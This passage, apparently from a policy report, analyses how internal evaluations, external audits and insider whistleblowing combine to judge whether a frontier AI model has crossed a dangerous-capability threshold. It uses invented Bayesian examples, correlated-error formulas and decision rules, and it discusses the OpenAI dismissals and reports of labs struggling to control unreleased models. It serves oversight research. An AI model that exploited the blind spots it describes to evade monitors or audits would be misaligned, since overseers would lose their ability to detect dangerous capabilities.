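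The timing gives some reason to suspect retaliation, since all three had recently criticised the direction of the company or the industry. But critics can also break confidentiality rules, and an employer may have good legal reasons not to publish details about former staff. thezvi, who is sympathetic to the three, concedes this. The public evidence therefore establishes neither a leak nor retaliation. Even a full account of the dismissals might reveal nothing about a capability threshold, because the complaints the three published concern monitoring, the pace of development and access for outsiders, not a hidden test result.

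The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI has continued to work with METR and included it in its November programme of embedded assessments, though the programme limits contact between evaluators and staff.

### When staff talk to outside evaluators

Korbak's work with METR fell somewhere between an audit, where the company approves the conversation, and whistleblowing, where the employee bypasses the company and relies on the law for protection. An employee who works with evaluators every day can move from one to the other in a single conversation.

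Suppose an evaluator asks an engineer for the logs of a cyber test. The engineer can hand over the logs the company has approved as part of the audit. If the engineer also mentions that another team has logs of ten more attempts, that information is crucial to the evaluator, but the company could call sharing it an unauthorised disclosure. Sending the same information over Signal may break company policy regardless of what the message contains. California's whistleblower law might not protect the engineer in either case.

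A similar dispute arose in April 2024, when OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Labenz, by contrast, was an outside tester who went to the board and lost his place in the programme.

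In their letter, the three asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could specify in writing the approved channels and what an employee may volunteer, and promise not to punish honest answers. Written rules would also help the company, because an employee who leaked real secrets could no longer claim that the rules were unclear. Without them, staff may say less. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". If she is right, the dismissals have made audits less reliable too, whatever OpenAI's reasons for them.

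### Why so few insiders come forward

Koch estimates that a few thousand people worldwide could see the most serious problems, such as a loss of control over a model. Labenz expects only a few dozen of them to ever seriously consider raising the alarm. Secrecy within companies limits what each person sees. Labenz cites a former OpenAI employee who often could not tell the person sitting next to him what he was working on. Probably far fewer people have seen every result behind a particular threshold decision.

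Insiders who speak out have a lot to lose. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, though the company backed down after press coverage. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that this uncertainty discourages other staff from speaking out.

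Many staff also don't know how to report a problem. Koch described these results from an AIWI survey of people at frontier companies:

- 55% worked at a company that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know that it existed.
- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something was a serious risk.
- More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
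- None were confident that the government would understand their concern or act on it.

The vast majority had received no training on whistleblowing. Similarly, in November 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave all eight companies it assessed a score of zero for training staff about it.

The survey's percentages are uncertain because Koch did not say how many people answered. AIWI also distributed the survey partly through its own network, which may overrepresent people who were already worried or distrusted their employer. Companies have changed some policies since the survey. AIWI has worked with Coventry University to design a newer survey, which asks trivia questions only a real employee could answer, to screen out impostors. AIWI plans to publish a report.

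Respondents' doubts about their ability to judge risk are a reason to be cautious in interpreting insiders' reports as well as their silence. An engineer who sees six successes in ten attempts may not know that another team found a fault in the simulated network. Journalists and the public cannot check the engineer's account without the logs, which the company can withhold while denying the account.

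An invented example shows how much a report should change an outsider's mind. Suppose a developer conceals a crossing in 5% of its threshold decisions, and insiders report 20% of these cases. Suppose they also make a mistaken or false report after 2% of honest decisions. A report then raises the probability of concealment from 5% to about 34%, which is enough to justify an investigation but not a verdict. If nobody reports anything, the probability falls only to about 4%, because most concealed crossings would go unreported.

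## Combining the three routes into one verdict

Internal evaluation, external audit and whistleblowing tend to fail for different reasons, so together they can support a verdict that none could support alone.

| | Internal evaluation | External audit | Whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects best | Abilities that take long runs, fine-tuning or unreleased checkpoints to bring out | Weak tests, selective reporting, risks the developer has little reason to look for | Hidden results, skipped tests, undisclosed models |
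| Typical error | A dangerous model scores below the cut-off and staff accept the score | Auditors miss what they lacked the time or access to find | The insider saw only part of the evidence, or nobody comes forward |
| Access needed | Full access, which the developer already has | Fine-tuning (AL2) for a sound rule-out, and company records to detect omissions | Whatever the insider's job provides |
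| Speed | Days to weeks | Weeks to months, or continuous for an embedded team | Immediate once someone speaks, though checking the report can take months |
| Cost | Staff and computing time | Roughly $300,000 to several million dollars | Little for the public, possibly a career for the insider |
| Incentives | A finding of "above" delays revenue | Auditors need developers for access and sometimes fees, but alarming findings attract attention | Pay, equity and visas favour silence; a reward or a grievance favours speaking |

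Auditors can face pressure to find dangerous capabilities as well as pressure to play them down. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that dramatic findings about a new model attract media attention, which encourages evaluation organisations to look for them.

### How the routes cover each other's gaps

An external audit can reveal that a developer tested badly or reported only its best results. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit at moderate assurance (AAL-2) can detect such selective reporting. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) adds that outsiders can contribute independent methods and extra expertise.

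Auditors at that level still assume that the areas they sampled represent the whole company, so they can miss an undisclosed model or training run. Insiders may know where it is but often lack proof, which an auditor can supply. In the earlier example, an engineer had seen six successes in ten attempts, which the system card left out. An auditor with access to the records could find the logs, ask why the team omitted the results and repeat the attempts. Brundage and colleagues make insiders part of their highest assurance level, AAL-4, which includes bounties for people who reveal hidden computing power.

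However, extra evidence does not always help. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes alternative arguments, each of which supports a claim by itself, from complementary arguments, all of which the claim needs. Two good tests of the same hacking ability are alternatives. But a rule-out also needs the tested checkpoint to match the released one and the threat model to cover the likely attacks. If the tests were run on the wrong checkpoint, running more of them on it would not fix the mismatch.

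A rule-out that needs several claims to be true can be less certain than any one of them. If it needs five claims and each is 95% certain, the rule-out is 75% certain if no two claims can be false together, and 95% certain if the claims can only be false together. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that methods that treat such claims as independent can make a more thorough argument look weaker because it lists more claims.

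### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, before any testing, a model has a 30% chance of being above a threshold. The developer's internal test catches 70% of models above the threshold and clears 90% of safe ones. An external test, whose errors are independent of the internal test's, catches 80% and clears 90%. An insider credibly reports a crossing for 20% of models above the threshold and 1% of safe ones.

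The table follows 10,000 such models and keeps only those that match the evidence so far:

| Evidence | Models above the threshold | Models below it | Chance of being above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30% |
| Internal test says "below" | 900 | 6,300 | 12.5% |
| External test agrees | 180 | 5,670 | 3% |
| Both say "below", but an insider reports a crossing | 36 | 57 | 39% |
| Both say "below" and no insider reports | 144 | 5,613 | 2.5% |

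Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures a result's value by how much it changes the odds. The internal result divides the odds that the system has crossed the threshold by 3, and the external result divides them by 4.5. The insider's report multiplies them by 20, so one report can outweigh two clean tests. A crossing is still less likely than not, because crossings are so rare among systems that pass both tests that most insider reports about those systems are mistaken.

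A test's false alarms matter as much as its misses. Kaur compares a procedure that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones with a procedure that flags 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. Five clean results from the second are weaker evidence than one from the first, because even acceptable models rarely get a clean result from the second. To learn these rates, evaluators have to try their methods on models with a known ability, as in the hidden-ability exercises described earlier. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report the detection rates, so readers of a system card usually have no real rates to substitute for the invented figures.

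The verdict also depends on the starting estimate, so two people can accept every result and still disagree about the verdict. Someone who began at 60% instead of 30% would end at 10% after the same two clean tests.

### When two tests count as one

If the external team repeats the internal team's errors, its agreement adds nothing and the chance stays at 12.5%. Partial overlap gives something in between. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula for the chance that two reviewers both miss a fault, where *a* and *b* are their separate miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses:

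P(both miss) = *ab* + *ρ* √(*a*(1 − *a*) *b*(1 − *b*))

If two teams have miss rates of 30% and 20% and work independently, they will both miss 6% of crossings. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses raises that to 15%. Two clean results then leave about a 7% chance that the model is above the threshold, compared with 3% for independent teams.

Separate teams can make the same mistakes without copying each other. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a software experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Two evaluation teams could likewise build their own tests from the same threat model and both overlook an attacker who finishes the last few steps by hand.

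AI reviewers have the same problem. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes a study by Kohli in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. For *n* reviewers with the same pairwise correlation *ρ*, the effective number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), so Kohli's result implies a correlation of about 0.44. At 0.5, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only two independent reviewers. The judges assessed short language tasks, not dangerous capabilities, so the exact figure may not carry over. But evaluators already use AI agents to read transcripts, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, and agents built on the developer's own model could share that model's blind spots.

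Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence on who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and whether the company could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade. An auditor appointed by a regulator would therefore score zero if it used the company's own model to analyse logs that the company could rewrite. The scheme is for audits of AI agents, and they estimated its benefits from assumed detection rates, not real audits. Taking the lowest grade is blunt, but it means a prestigious appointment can't make up for weak evidence.

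Few outside teams exist to provide this independence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators work with multiple developers, and developers fund some of them. One team's blind spot could therefore affect the verdicts on several companies' models.

An outside team can reduce the overlap by choosing its own tasks and methods before it sees the developer's results. It should put most of its effort where a different answer would change the decision. In the example, two clean tests leave 3% if they are independent and 12.5% if they are not. If the developer would add safeguards above 10%, independence determines whether it adds them.

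### What a report or a silence is worth

Silence lowers the estimate only from 3% to 2.5%, so a company that points to the absence of complaints is offering very little evidence.

Better reporting channels would make silence more informative. If insiders reported 60% of true crossings instead of 20%, with the same 1% rate of mistaken reports, silence would lower the estimate to 1.3% and a report would raise it to 66%. If rewards for reporting also raised the rate of mistaken reports to 5%, a report would raise the estimate to only 28%. Rewards therefore need to be paired with a way to screen reports.

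*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests training and testing staff so that they can recognise a violation, and offering financial rewards. It also describes having inspectors meet every employee for the same length of time, so that the company cannot tell who reported a problem. An employee's denial in such an interview is better evidence that there is no problem than the silence of an employee who was never asked.

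Investigators should ask what each source saw directly, because several reports may rest on the same evidence. In November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen sources for a story that Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to control unreleased models, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Some of those sources may have heard about the same tests from the same colleagues, in which case multiplying the odds by 20 for each source would produce near certainty by counting the same evidence repeatedly. Trouble controlling a model also does not establish that it has crossed a particular capability threshold.

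### How detection depends on the range of tests

In the example, each test has a fixed detection rate. In practice, the rate depends on how far past the threshold the model is and on whether anyone has built tests for that level of capability. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this mathematically.

They assume that evaluators can place all dangers on a single scale, *y*, and order their tests along it. A function *r*(*y*) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects, and tests for levels above the model's true ability always fail. If the threshold is at *y*\* and the model's true level is *y*ₜ, the chance that the evaluators have missed the crossing is:

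P(missed) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ

Only tests between the threshold and the model's true level can detect a crossing. Just after the model crosses, that range is so narrow that evaluators will almost certainly miss the crossing. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, they would miss it 61% of the time when the model was one unit past the threshold, and 8% of the time when it was five units past.

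Bova and colleagues compare a weak and a strong set of tests on a scale from 0 to 10. These are the chances of never detecting the crossing, even once the model has reached the top of the scale:

| Scenario | Weak tests | Strong tests |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 5, equal sensitivity at all levels | Just under 10% | Almost zero |
| Threshold at 5, sensitivity collapses above 6 | About 40% | About 10% |
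| Threshold set above the point where sensitivity collapses | Over 80% | Over 80% |

Strong tests barely help in the last row because they all target levels below the threshold. Under the model, it is therefore better to divide a testing budget between abilities close to those of current systems and more dangerous ones. Evaluators who test only near the current level are unprepared for a jump, while those who test only beyond the threshold can't see a system approaching it, so a developer may have no safeguards ready.

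The formula can also show where an outside team would help most. In the 40% case, a second team with the same range of tests and independent errors would cut the miss rate to about 17%. A team that tested only levels 6 to 10, at a sensitivity of 0.5, would cut it to about 6%. Repeating the developer's tests helps detect dishonesty or carelessness, but harder tests are better for finding a crossing that the developer's tests could not reach.

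The model assumes there are no false alarms, so it cannot be used to weigh misses against unnecessary safeguards. It also treats new test results as independent of older ones at the same level, which excludes the shared errors described above. Its single scale cannot represent an AI system whose danger comes from combining several moderate abilities. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that they could not infer sensitivity rates from published evaluations. Their percentages illustrate how gaps in testing matter and are not estimates for any real company.

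### Three rules for acting on the evidence

A probability becomes a decision only with a cut-off. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the standard formula, which applies to dangerous models as well as to factory parts:

cut-off = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

This matches the *C/D* rule from the start of the report, provided that the loss from a miss excludes what the safeguards would have cost anyway. The cut-off is 50% if the loss from a miss equals the loss from a false alarm, 10% if it is 9 times as large, and 1% if it is 99 times as large.

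A developer could act only on proof, which here means a result of "above" on both tests. It could apply safeguards when any one route indicates a crossing. Or it could act whenever it cannot rule out a crossing, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. This last rule also needs a numerical cutoff, and the table uses a 1% chance of a crossing. The table shows the results of applying each rule to 100 models like the one in the example, 30 of which are above the threshold. Losses are measured in units of one false alarm.

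| Rule | Missed crossings | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | If it costs 9 | If it costs 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on proof | 13.2 | 0.7 | 14 | 120 | 1,308 |
| Any one route triggers | 1.4 | 13.9 | 15 | 27 | 156 |
| Act unless the chance is below 1% | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Each rule has the lowest loss in one column. Waiting for proof makes sense only if missing a dangerous model is about as bad as delaying a safe one, which is hard to believe when the threshold concerns mass-casualty weapons. The 1% rule requires action on every model in the example, because even after two clean tests and no insider report, the probability that a model is dangerous is still 2.5%. Getting from 30% to below 1% would take evidence that divides the odds by about 42, but all the clean evidence together divides them by only about 17.

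If a crossing could be ruled out only when its probability was below 5%, the cautious rule would normally give the same verdict as the any-alarm rule, which acts when any one route raises an alarm. The probability of a crossing is at least 35% after a single alarm from any route and 2.5% after none. But if the external team has copied the internal team's errors, the probability is about 10% even with no alarms. The cautious rule then still calls for action, while the any-alarm rule does not and misses 24% of crossings instead of 5%. The any-alarm rule is easier to write into a policy, but it needs a separate requirement that the routes be independent.

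### The case against the cautious rule

The cautious rule restricts many safe models. In cybersecurity, these restrictions can themselves cause harm, because defenders could have used the model to find and repair flaws before an attacker found them. Suppose, as in the report's first example, that safeguards cost $100 million and would avert $1 billion of expected harm if the model is dangerous. If keeping the model from defenders allowed another $100 million in damage, the probability of a crossing needed to justify the safeguards would rise from 10% to 20%, so a 12.5% chance would no longer be enough.

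The rule may also never switch off once models reach the top of every available test, and staff may come to treat the warning as routine.

These objections are good reasons not to impose every safeguard at the first doubt. They are weaker against measures that grow with the probability. Suppose a light package of monitoring and tighter security costs $10 million and averts half of the $1 billion. It is worth having above a 2% chance. The remaining measures, including restricted release, cost another $90 million and avert the other half, so they are worth adding only above 18%:

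| Evidence in the example | Chance of a crossing | Justified response |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests clean, errors independent | 3% | Light package |
| Both tests clean, errors shared | 12.5% | Light package |
| Both tests clean, but an insider reports | 39% | Everything |

A developer can also reduce what defenders lose by giving vetted security teams access while the general release is on hold. It can attach a deadline and a planned test to each restriction, so that the restriction ends if the new evidence is good enough. If evaluators have no test that could change the estimate, the developer should say so and justify the restrictions as lasting.

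### When the routes disagree

In the example, when the two tests disagree, the chance that the system has crossed the threshold is 53% if only the external test puts it above and 40% if only the internal test does. Neither team's result should automatically override the other's, and both probabilities are high enough to justify the full safeguards while someone finds the cause of the disagreement.

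Two teams may get different results because they tested different checkpoints, allowed different computing budgets or scored cheating differently, or because one used a version that still refused some requests. If one team got a real success that the other could not, the verdict should normally rest on that success, since the other team's failure doesn't show that the system lacks the capability. If both ran the same task and differ by only one or two successes, they should pool their attempts instead of arguing over which side of the cut-off each result falls on.

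When an insider reports a crossing but two tests find none, a targeted check is warranted. Suppose an auditor recovers the missing logs and runs a new test that correctly classifies 90% of models above the threshold and 90% of those below it. A result of "above" would raise the probability that the model has crossed the threshold from 39% to 85%, while a result of "below" would lower it to about 7%.

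The new test, like the original ones, needs a plan fixed in advance. Bova and colleagues warn that developers may dismiss early warnings as false positives and then commission tests to justify the dismissal.

Some disagreements would remain even with perfect testing, because the parties read "meaningful assistance" differently or began with different estimates of the risk. At present, the developer usually decides these. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined how companies respond to outside findings. Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. This shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has acted on a finding. It doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of the findings, because they may have fixed some problems without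 announcing it or crediting the evaluator. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider set of 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

A board committee could overrule the company's executives, but it shares their interest in the company's success. A government agency could bind the company, though it would need technical staff and protection from political pressure. A standing panel of accredited evaluators would be closer to what the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues preferred, but it would have only the authority a law or contract gave it. Gomez and colleagues leave to future research how internal auditors, outside evaluators, safety teams and boards should divide these roles.

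Any of these bodies would have to rely on judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't yet make structured claims that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. Her subject is loss of control, where measurement is less developed than in cybersecurity, but vague capability thresholds create the same difficulty. A deciding body should therefore publish its estimate, its cut-off and its reasons, so that others can see whether they disagree about the evidence or about the consequences of a wrong verdict.

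A policy could let the developer, an auditor or a regulator start temporary safeguards on any credible alarm, but require agreement from someone with no stake in the release before anyone lifts them. This would make misses less likely but lead to more false alarms. To limit the disruption from false alarms, the policy could give the deciding body a fixed period, such as 30 days, to confirm the safeguards or explain why it needs longer.
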